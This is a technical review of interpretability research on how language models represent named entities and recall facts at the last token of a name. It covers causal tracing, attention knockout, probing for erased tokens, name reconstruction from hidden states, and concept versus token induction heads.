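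$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{noise, } h_i^\ell \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Here $o$ is the correct object, such as "Seattle". The main experiment covered 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the state at the last subject token after layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. The only other site with strong effects was the prompt's last token in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

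When the noise also covered the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller but still peaked at the last subject token. This suggests that the last subject token doesn't stand out merely because it is the last one with noise.

The same method can restore the output of attention or the MLPs instead of a whole hidden state. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so the experiment restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

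A restored state could contain only the name's identity, with the fact added later. A further test restored a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLPs there at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention at its noisy values did not produce this change. This suggests that the MLPs between these layers turn a recognized name into a representation from which the model can get the answer.

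GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) gave similar results, though attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX, restoring a state at an earlier subject token lowered the probability of the correct answer on average.

### How the answer leaves the name

Causal tracing finds states that can recover an answer, but it doesn't show how the information travels from those states to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each. They blocked attention between chosen positions over several neighboring layers, a method they call attention knockout. To block attention from position $r$ to position $c$, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to $-\infty$, which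 makes the attention weight zero.

Blocking the last token of the prompt from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

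Geva and colleagues then tested which subject token matters by blocking all but one in GPT-2. The prediction usually remained intact when they left only the last subject token unblocked, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50–100% when they left only the first or only the second-to-last. This is probably the most direct evidence for the last-token convention, because it compares positions within the same name.

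Geva and colleagues also measured how much the hidden state at the last subject token reflects the subject in general. For each subject, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it. They then applied the logit lens to the hidden state and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in that collection. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, a process they call subject enrichment. It was much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt. The average of the raw token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

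The measure is loose, since a word can appear in a paragraph about a subject without expressing a fact about it. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", but also "3" and "2", which are probably just numbers that tend to follow a film title.

The last step is extraction, in which attention brings the answer to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction when the top token in an attention layer's output at that position matched the model's final answer. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one extraction.

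| What the end of the prompt could not read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Most of the loss from blocking attention to the subject comes from its last token, but the earlier subject tokens account for another 7.5 percentage points in GPT-2 and 13.3 in GPT-J. Part of the earlier tokens' effect may be an artifact, because many prompts begin with the subject, and blocking attention to a prompt's first position does substantial damage whatever word is there.

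For these extractions, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's hidden state in GPT-2 and found that the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore does more than copy the top-ranked word, and the logit lens can miss a fact that the state contains.

Some of the knowledge appears to be stored in the attention heads. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of at least one head linked a subject token directly to the answer. This token isn't always the subject's last one, as in "iPod Classic", where one head links "iPod" to "Apple". The analysis uses raw token embeddings instead of the states that the head receives, so it only approximates what the head does.

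### The multi-token embedding hypothesis

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind examined fact lookup in more detail in a series of posts called "Fact Finding". They asked Pythia 2.8B whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Most surnames don't determine the sport, so the model has to combine the parts of the name.

The team proposed that the early layers produce a "multi-token embedding" at the last token of a known name. This vector would represent the whole name, as an ordinary embedding represents a single token. Linear projections of the vector would then reveal facts about the person.

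To test this, the team built a probe from the model's own weights instead of training one. They combined the weights of a layer 16 attention head, which reads the last token of the athlete's name, with the model's output vectors for the three sports. When this probe replaced everything from layer 16 onward, it gave the correct sport for 98% of the athletes. Applied to earlier layers, it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6, compared with about 33% for guessing. Because the model uses these weights to answer, this is better evidence than a trained probe with the same accuracy.

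The experiments also separate how the model gathers tokens from how it looks up facts. The team replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages, so that athlete-specific information could no longer move between positions in those layers. Accuracy fell only slightly, so layers 0 and 1 had already done most of the gathering. The probe could read the sport only poorly from the output of those two layers, but the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then made it readable.

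For two-token names, the result of the gathering step can be approximated as the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Each token has a different vector for each role, so "Duncan" as a first name remains distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. On this account, attention combines the two names, and the MLPs then map the combination to a particular person.

The lookup also depended little on the rest of the prompt. When the team gave the model only a start marker and the athlete's name, the probe remained fairly accurate. With both this shortened prompt and the averaged attention, accuracy reached 94% if enough MLP layers were included and 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6.

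These results cover one kind of fact in one model. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability, which may have included some lucky guesses. Accuracy improved gradually as they added layers, so there is no single layer where recognition ends and recall begins.

In another post of the series, Google DeepMind asked whether early layers work mainly on nearby tokens in general. The team ran passages from the Pile, a large text collection, then repeated the run with only the last few tokens before a chosen position. They compared the two hidden states at that position:

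$$\text{similarity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{full}} - \mu,\; h_{\text{short}} - \mu\right)$$

Subtracting $\mu$, the average hidden state over all tokens, removes what every state has in common. With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually until about layer 10, then changed little until it rose in the final layer. With only the current token, the similarity was much lower even after the first layer, so the early layers draw on neighboring tokens.

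But the specialization is partial. Even with ten tokens of context, the states usually differed noticeably from those with the full text. Tokens made of letters, including word fragments, were almost unaffected by the cut after the first layer, while punctuation and common words such as "of" and "the" changed more. The team suggests that the model must combine a fragment with its neighbors before it can do much else with it, whereas it can start adding information from farther away to a comma's state. The vector at the end of a name is therefore mostly local in early layers, but it probably contains more of the surrounding text in later ones.

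### Known and unknown entities

If facts about an entity gather at the last token of its name, it should also be possible to tell from that token when the model knows no facts about the entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They examined the entity's final token because earlier work on factual recall had found the relevant information there.

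Using sparse autoencoders, they searched the states at that token for features that are active on known entities but not unknown ones, or the reverse. Their score for a known-entity feature is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The best features worked across all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan", while an unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar features.

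These features also affect whether the model answers a question. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them, and could make it decline questions about a famous player too. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and could lead the model to invent facts about a fictional player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The intervention covered both the entity's last token and the tokens that end the user's message, so it doesn't show how much the entity's last token contributes by itself.

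Another experiment changed activations only at the entity's last token. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature there made later attention heads attend less to the entity, including heads that normally extract its attributes. Strengthening the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. This suggests that the state at the end of a name holds both facts and a signal that influences whether attention heads extract those facts at later positions.

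The entity features reflect whether a model can recall facts about an entity in general. To predict whether a particular answer will be wrong, Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature, from layer 13 of the older Gemma 2B chat model. They read it at the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn, after the model has processed the whole question. Among questions that the model tried to answer, this feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable. The entity features separate known from unknown names much more clearly.

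### Replications in newer models

Most later work confirms the importance of the last subject token, but it does not always confirm the role of the MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing in 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts per model. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the last subject token had strong effects, as in the original work. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention mattered more.

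Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers, but their evidence is mixed. If early attention were essential, holding it at its noisy values should have removed most of the effect, but this barely reduced the effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. They argue that the test doesn't fully suppress attention, and a stronger intervention, setting attention outputs to zero, supported their conclusion. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it isn't an independent case. Early attention also gathers information from the name's earlier tokens, so damaging it could prevent recall even if the facts are stored elsewhere.

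*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including a Qwen model, and found the early site at the last subject token in all of them, with the MLPs as the main contributor. The evidence across model families is therefore stronger for the last subject token than for any particular component as the source of the fact.

Evidence from newer models also suggests that the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the entity does. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the state at the final token in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test copied the final state from a prompt for the language of France into a prompt for the capital of France. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, these patches began to change the answer to "French" reliably at layer 10. Patches from a prompt for the capital of Japan began to produce "Tokyo"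 only at layer 20. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which repeated attention knockout on prompts in English and other languages, places the movement of both relation and entity information in layers 10 to 20, so the two stages may overlap more in some models.

### When an earlier token decides

When the start of a name makes the rest predictable, as "The Eiff" does, the decisive state may come before the last token. The original causal traces contain several such cases besides "Madame de Montesson". For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", which is enough to suggest Microsoft. For the fact that "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters in Tokyo, it was "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had a negative effect. The last letter was decisive for "NTFS", another Microsoft product, because the earlier letters give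 little indication of its maker. In some traces, no single token of the name had a strong effect.

In these cases, the last token may still hold the fact. After a trace restores the state at "Windows", later layers can still pass its content to "Player" and from there to the end of the prompt. Attention knockout on the same names could test whether the end of the prompt gets the fact directly from "Windows". Without that test, researchers studying names with an informative first word and a generic last one should examine both tokens.

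A title before a name causes fewer problems, at least in early layers. Google DeepMind found that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" didn't substantially change the hidden state at the end of the name. But the span has to include any suffix that identifies the entity, because the states at "Elizabeth" cannot reflect the "II" that comes after it in "Queen Elizabeth II". If the suffix is only a generic word such as "Electric", the most useful state may come before it.

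### When the question comes first

In "The Space Needle is in", the name comes before the relation, so the hidden states at the name cannot depend on the relation. In "The capital of France is", the model can use "capital of" when it processes "France". The vector at "France" could then contain general facts about the country, a partial answer to the prompt, or both.

Geva and colleagues compared prompts that put the subject first with prompts that put the relation first. Subject information moved to the end of the prompt in the same layers in both. Blocking the relation did more damage, and over more layers, when the relation came first, but they attribute this to the special role of the first position in GPT models.

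In Agarwal's prompts, the relation comes before the entity. In the early and middle layers, patching the state at the entity's token, for example from "Japan" to "France", changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while patching the end of the prompt changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers, the figures were 2–4% at the entity and 88–97% at the end. The entity's position thus holds the decisive information until the model moves it to a later position, after which patching the entity's state has little effect.

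But both prompts in each pair asked for the same relation, so a successful patch could have transferred either "Japan" or "Tokyo". Patching from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital would help distinguish the two. Agarwal also treats each entity as one token position, so his results don't compare the tokens within a name.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a subject's state can depend on other parts of the prompt. Its experiments used prompts that contain a time expression, which matters for facts that change. The prediction got worse when the subject's tokens couldn't attend to the time expression in earlier layers, or when the end of the prompt couldn't attend to it in later layers. The subject's vector can therefore be specific to a date. The finding that context hardly matters for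 athletes' sports, which rarely change, may not apply to facts that change more often. To get a vector that doesn't depend on one particular context, a researcher can put the entity's name first in the prompt or average its vector over many contexts.

### When later tokens describe an earlier entity

Information about an entity can also appear after its last token, even on tokens that describe someone else. Bogdan and Lindsey found this in Qwen3-32B, where probes could read a character's trait from the next character's description. The probes also showed that the model represents the two characters' traits differently.

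They used 10,000 prompts with 15 possible traits. The probe contained several classifiers, which they call slots, and learned which ones to use for each character. For character $e$ at position $t$, its prediction is

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\right)$$

where $W_k$ holds the trait directions of slot $k$, and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight that the probe gives this slot. With one slot, average accuracy over all characters described so far was 29.7%, compared with about 7% for guessing. A second slot raised it to 47.0%, and four slots reached 56.3%. One slot specialized in the character under description and another in the previous one. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" correspond to different directions. A second slot produced a similar gain in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct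 and Qwen3-0.6B.

The model uses these copies to compare neighboring characters, though not to answer whether anyone in a list is tall. Bogdan and Lindsey took a list where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, and steered the state at "cool" as if the previous character were uncool. The model then became more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits.

For questions about one character, these results favor that character's own tokens over later ones. They don't directly test the last token of a name, because the probes read sentence-ending periods and the traits came from the prompt rather than from training. They also show a problem with interpreting a vector at a later name. A feature active on Bob's tokens may describe Alice, and Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the usual method of labelling features from the immediately surrounding text could assign it to the wrong person.

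## What the last token keeps of the name itself

The hidden state at the end of a name can supply facts about the entity, such as which city the Space Needle is in, but it doesn't have to contain the name. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", a model might keep the token "Star" alongside what it has learned about the films. Or it might replace both tokens with a vector that stands for the films and no longer encodes how their name is written. Researchers have tested this by trying to read a name's tokens from its last hidden state, and by having the model write the name from that state.

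### Probes for neighboring tokens

Feucht and colleagues expected the hidden state at "Wars" to encode the preceding token, "Star", but found nearly the opposite. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at position $t+i$ from the hidden state at position $t$, so $i=-1$ is the previous token and $i=0$ is the current one. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each offset from −3 to 1, using 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. They then applied the probes to the subjects of factual prompts that the model completes correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b).

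In general text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declines gradually across layers. At the last token of a subject, it drops sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the earlier ones. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. In both models, they found the same drop at the last tokens of named entities in Wikipedia articles and of ordinary words split into several tokens.

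The drop was weaker at the first and middle tokens of the same subjects. It was absent for single-token subjects, where the probes could read the previous token in nearly 100% of cases. Erasure therefore seems to occur when several tokens are combined, rather than for names in general. The probes also probably didn't fail merely because they were trained on too few names, since they would then have failed at the first and middle tokens too.

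### The erasure score

If erasure marks the places where a model combines tokens into a unit, it could reveal which units the model has learned. Feucht and colleagues built a score for this purpose. It starts from the drop in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(\text{token at } t+i \mid h_t^{1}) - P^{(9)}(\text{token at } t+i \mid h_t^{9})$$

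For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i \in \{-2,-1\}} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if position $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. A sequence gets a high score if its own tokens become hard to read while the tokens before it stay readable.

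If each word in "We watched Star Wars" is one token, the score for "Star Wars" has five terms. The drops in this table are invented for illustration.

| Position of the hidden state | Token to predict | Sign | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | + | 0.8 |
| Wars | Star | + | 0.7 |
| Wars | watched | − | 0.1 |
| Star | watched | − | 0.1 |
| Star | We | − | 0.0 |

The score is $(0.8 + 0.7 - 0.1 - 0.1 - 0.0)/5 = 0.26$. The negative terms penalize a sequence that starts too late. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the state at "g" loses information about "Cal", the fragment "gary" gets a lower score.

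Dividing by $1+2n$ doesn't make sequences of different lengths fully comparable. If every token inside a name vanished and nothing changed outside it, the score would be 2/5 (0.40) for a two-token name and 4/7 (0.57) for a three-token name. Higher scores are possible only if the tokens before the sequence become easier to read. By this formula, the score of 0.72 for the two-token word "storm" in Llama-2-7b must come partly from the tokens before it.

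Feucht and colleagues extracted a vocabulary by scoring every possible sequence in 500 Wikipedia articles, dividing each article into the highest-scoring non-overlapping sequences, and keeping those that appeared more than once. This produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "North Dakota", "Czech Republic" and "Kuwait", but also fragments such as "enn State". About 45% were complete multi-token words or named entities, but recall was only 1.6% for both words and entities. For Llama-3-8b, about 5% of the sequences were words or entities, and recall was 0.1% or less. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "by per capita income", which may be genuine units for a model with a larger vocabulary.

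Recall may be low partly because of the rule that a sequence must appear at least twice. Feucht and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of a model's internal units to compare with. Even so, erasure is clear when averaged over thousands of names but much too irregular to show whether a model treats a particular name as a unit.

### Why an unreadable token may still be there

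A linear probe can fail even when the hidden state still contains the information. The probe has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can find "Star" only if the model represents a previous "Star" in much the same way whatever word follows. If the model gave "Star Wars" its own direction, the probe would fail even if that direction identified both tokens perfectly. The probe could learn such a direction only from many examples of "Star Wars", and most of the test sequences never occurred in the probe's training text.

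Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test shows that this is possible in the same model. Llama-2-7B could write out most multi-token words from the last token's state. The comparison isn't exact, because this worked best with states from layers 5 to 7, while Feucht and colleagues place the loss of readable tokens at around layer 10.

There is also a mathematical reason why the information can't disappear completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The proof looks at the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

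$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Here $r(s;\theta)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, and $d$ is zero when the two prompts have the same state. In transformers with smooth activation functions, $d$ is a real-analytic function of the parameters $\theta$, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that give the two prompts different states. A randomly initialized model therefore gives them different states with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

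So "Star Wars" and "Clone Wars" always leave different states at "Wars". But the theorem sets no minimum size for the difference, which could be too small for any later layer to use. The practical recovery algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. They leave efficient recovery from a single state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats the problem as computational, since the correct answer is unique but hard to find.

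In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a small transformer and trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from the last token's final hidden state. The decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens when the transformer had been trained to predict the next token, barely more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained transformer. It recovered 33.5% when the transformer had been trained to reproduce its input. Badger argues that next-token training does little to make a model store the whole input in one vector, because the model can still access the earlier tokens.

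A 512-token passage is far harder to store than a three-token name, so the 5% figure isn't an estimate for names, but the explanation is still relevant to them. While the model processes the text after "Star Wars", its attention heads can still attend to the states at "Star", so the state at "Wars" doesn't need to preserve the spelling.

### Regenerating a name from one hidden state

The most direct test for names asks the model to write the name from its last hidden state. Morand and colleagues call this entity mention reconstruction. They took sentences from CoNLL-2003, ran them through a model and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then gave the same model two input vectors in place of token embeddings, the saved state and a learned vector $\theta_\ell$, and let it generate text. The learned vector, which they call a task vector, works as a prompt that means roughly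 "write the name this state came from". They trained one for each layer $\ell$ and kept the model's weights fixed:

$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\text{names}} \log P\left(t_a, \ldots, t_b \mid h_b^\ell, \theta\right)$$

Here $t_a, \ldots, t_b$ are the tokens of the name and $h_b^\ell$ is the hidden state at its last token. The same task vector has to work for every name. In Phi-2 the vector has only 2,560 numbers, so it can hardly store the names, and the information about them must come from the hidden state and the model's weights.

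In a second version of the test, the model also received the original sentence and could copy the name from it. As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences whose last token ended a word, and trained new task vectors for them. The table shows the best exact-match results for Phi-2.

| What the model had to write | From the hidden state alone | With the original sentence |
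|---|---|---|
| Names | about 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

Pythia-6.9B and Phi-3 also reached up to about 65% without the sentence, and states from the middle layers worked best. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not in general store the entire name. They also conclude that models have mechanisms specific to entities, because the same method largely fails on arbitrary sequences.

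The first row supports the first conclusion fairly well, although exact match is a strict measure that counts "New York City" as an error if the text had "NYC". The control is harder to interpret, because names are also more predictable than random sequences. Someone who knows that a name ends in "Tower" has a reasonable chance of guessing "Eiffel", but can't guess the two tokens before an arbitrary word nearly as easily. A control with frequent phrases that aren't names would separate the effect of predictability from that of any special treatment of entities.

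The 19% in the control is more surprising, since the model only had to find a token in the sentence and copy it with the two before it. Unlike these sequences, names have a natural beginning, which the model may be able to detect. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) found that such boundaries are easy to read with a probe of only 274,000 parameters, using hidden states from layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B. The probe compares pairs of tokens to judge whether they belong to the same name, and adds information from the last token and the one after it. Across 13 collections of labelled text, it found 93% of the labelled names. It also marked many spans that the collections don't label, but a language model judge accepted more than 90% of the probe's choices. This shows that the boundaries are available in early layers, but not that the model uses them when it copies a name.

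Copying and regeneration also overlap. When Morand and colleagues trained a task vector with the sentence present and then used it without the sentence, Phi-2 still wrote 41% of the names correctly. A vector trained without the sentence reached only 15% when the sentence was present. The 93% probably includes both names the model recalled from its weights and names it copied.

### Which names survive

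Morand and colleagues grouped names by their number of tokens and by how often they occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. Longer names tend to be rarer, but whether the model could reconstruct a name depended mainly on its frequency rather than its length. For frequent names, a state from the middle layers was usually enough for the model to write the whole name, almost as if it were a single entry in the vocabulary. This fits the idea that the state identifies the entity and the weights supply the spelling, since a model can learn a name's spelling only if the name occurs in its training text.

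The errors point the same way. These are some of the failures from layer 15 of Phi-2, without the original sentence:

| Name in the text | Name the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon |
| Wenchang | Changsha |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin |
| IGLS | GLIS |

A failed reconstruction can mean quite different things for a researcher who wants to use the vector. "Yangon" is another name for Rangoon, so the model identified the city and lost only the wording. Wenchang and Changsha are both Chinese cities, and Mancini and Mazzone are both Italian football managers, so in these cases the state preserved the type of entity but not its identity. "Peter Huber" gets only the surname right, and "IGLS" has the right letters in the wrong order.

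One vector is large enough to hold the information a model needs to spell a rare name, but the states that the model computes while reading usually don't contain it. Morand and colleagues started from random noise and optimized an input vector until Phi-2 wrote a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length.

### What averaging gains and loses

Mean pooling includes the earlier tokens directly in the vector. Morand and colleagues repeated their tests in Phi-2 with the mean and reconstructed names better than with the last token, both with and without the original sentence.

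At the embedding layer, the last-token vector contains nothing about the rest of the name, yet the model still wrote 33% of the names correctly from it. Only 13% of the names in the test set have a single token, so at least 20 percentage points must come from multi-token names that the model guessed from their final token. The 33% is a baseline for the 64% in the middle layers, because roughly half of that success doesn't require information from the earlier tokens.

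With the average of the embeddings, the score rose from 33% to 51%. The average contains every token but not their order, since

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(e_a + \cdots + e_b\right)$$

is the same for any arrangement of the tokens. The model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT", which looks like the pieces "IT", "AL" and "Y" in reverse. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, make the same objection to averaging the vectors for the words of "black hole", because "hole black" would get an identical vector. Averages from later layers are less vulnerable, since the state at each position can reflect the tokens before it. The last-token state from the middle layers also beat the averaged embeddings, by 64% to 51%, so the layers add more than a blend of the tokens.

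The advantage of averaging disappears when the aim is to read facts. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map from the vector of a landmark to the vector of its country, for example from "Eiffel tower" to "France":

$$h_{\text{country}} \approx W h_{\text{landmark}} + b$$

The experiment used 50 training examples and only facts the model knows. The model then wrote out the predicted vector as a name. With raw last-token states, the best layer gave the exact country 74% of the time. Averaged states did worse, and other relations gave similar results.

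| | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the name, embedding layer | 33% | 51% |
| Writing the name, middle layers | up to 64% | higher |
| Predicting a related entity | better | worse |

Facts about an entity gather mainly at its last token, so averaging in the earlier states probably adds information about the tokens but dilutes the facts. The experiment applied the same convention to landmarks and countries, so it doesn't show whether the landmark vector or the country vector caused the loss. The landmark vector is more likely, because country names tend to have fewer tokens.

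Morand and colleagues also trained a linear layer to "clean" the state before inserting it, in case the surrounding text had added noise. This improved reconstruction of the name but again made related entities harder to predict. Some of what the layer removed as noise may therefore have been knowledge about the entity. Because of this trade-off, researchers can't choose the best general-purpose vector by measuring how well it reproduces the name.

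### The Entity Lens

Researchers can apply the task vectors to any token in a text, including tokens that aren't part of a name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. Unlike the logit lens, it can produce a name of several tokens.

One demonstration of the lens uses the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2. At "Lights", the lens gives "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it gives "Eiffel Tower" after the last layer, although neither word occurs in the phrase. The state at "Lights" moves from the wording of the name toward the entity itself, which is consistent with token erasure.

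However, the lens always produces a name, because the task vectors were trained only on names. It produces "U.S. News & World Report" from the bare embedding of "The" and "Hague" from that of "landmark". A name in the output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents an entity at that token. The lens also gives a single answer, without the ranked alternatives that the logit lens provides.

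The version that also receives the original text needs even more caution. Morand and colleagues applied it to a sentence that mentions Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot and then refers to Mandelbrot as "the latter". At "latter", the lens correctly gives "Mandelbrot", but it does so even from the embedding layer, where the vector for "latter" contains nothing about the sentence. It also gives "Mandelbrot" from the embedding of the comma. In these cases the model must have found the name in the original text, so only the version without context can show what a particular state contains.

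### Two ways to copy

When a name already appears in the text, a model can write it again by copying one token at a time. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. If "Mand" followed a phrase earlier in the text and the phrase occurs again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Mand" and makes "Mand" more likely as the next token. This doesn't require a representation of the whole name.

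Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that besides the familiar induction heads, which they call token induction heads, models have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To tell the two kinds apart, they gave the model random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which consists of "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens and the "w", so the model should continue with "ax". In a corrupted version, the first half contained different tokens, so there was nothing to copy.

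They then took one head's output at the last random token of the second half and patched it from the intact run into the corrupted one. At that position the next token is "w". If the patch makes the later "ax" more probable, the head has carried information about more than the next token. The score averages this increase over 1,024 names and phrases $c$, where $c_2$ is the second token:

$$\text{concept copying} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{c}\left(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\right)$$

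For token induction heads, they measured the increase in the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Few heads scored high on both measures. No head raised the probability of a second random token by more than a third of the largest effect for real names, so the concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens. Single heads have tiny effects, though. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the second-ranked head.

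When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token induction heads attend to "window" and its concept induction heads attend to "ane". Across all heads, the concept copying score correlated with attention to the last tokens of names (0.44). These results are good support for the last-token convention because they show the model's own components taking a word's meaning from its last token.

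The strongest evidence for two routes comes from disabling whole groups of heads. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list that translated, transformed or repeated the first. They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the two groups had nearly opposite effects.

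| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Remains accurate | Remains accurate |

English words survive either intervention because the model can copy them by meaning or token by token. With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved phrases around, but largely kept the meaning. Llama-3-8b replaced a short Python loop with a different line of code that does the same thing, but the other models' versions were wrong.

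Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b showed a similar division on the word lists, with somewhat more overlap between the routes. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token induction heads also damaged translation and synonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the two routes may not have fully separated in this model, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

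A further experiment shows that the concept route depends little on spelling. The outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads were recorded while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then patched into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to write the Chinese word for "child". The heads had transferred the meaning, and the rest of the prompt determined the language and therefore the tokens.

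### Meaning and spelling in the same state

The two routes also provide a way to separate the contents of a hidden state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads' weights as filters. The output weights $O$ and value weights $V$ of an attention head determine what it takes from a state and passes on, so the sum over the top 80 concept induction heads extracts what these heads would copy:

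$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{\text{heads}} O V$$

They tested the filter with analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", where the closest vector should be "Beijing". Each vector came from the hidden state at the last token of a word in Llama-2-7b. On capital cities, accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% with filtered ones. A filter built from the token induction heads worked better for analogies about written form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing".

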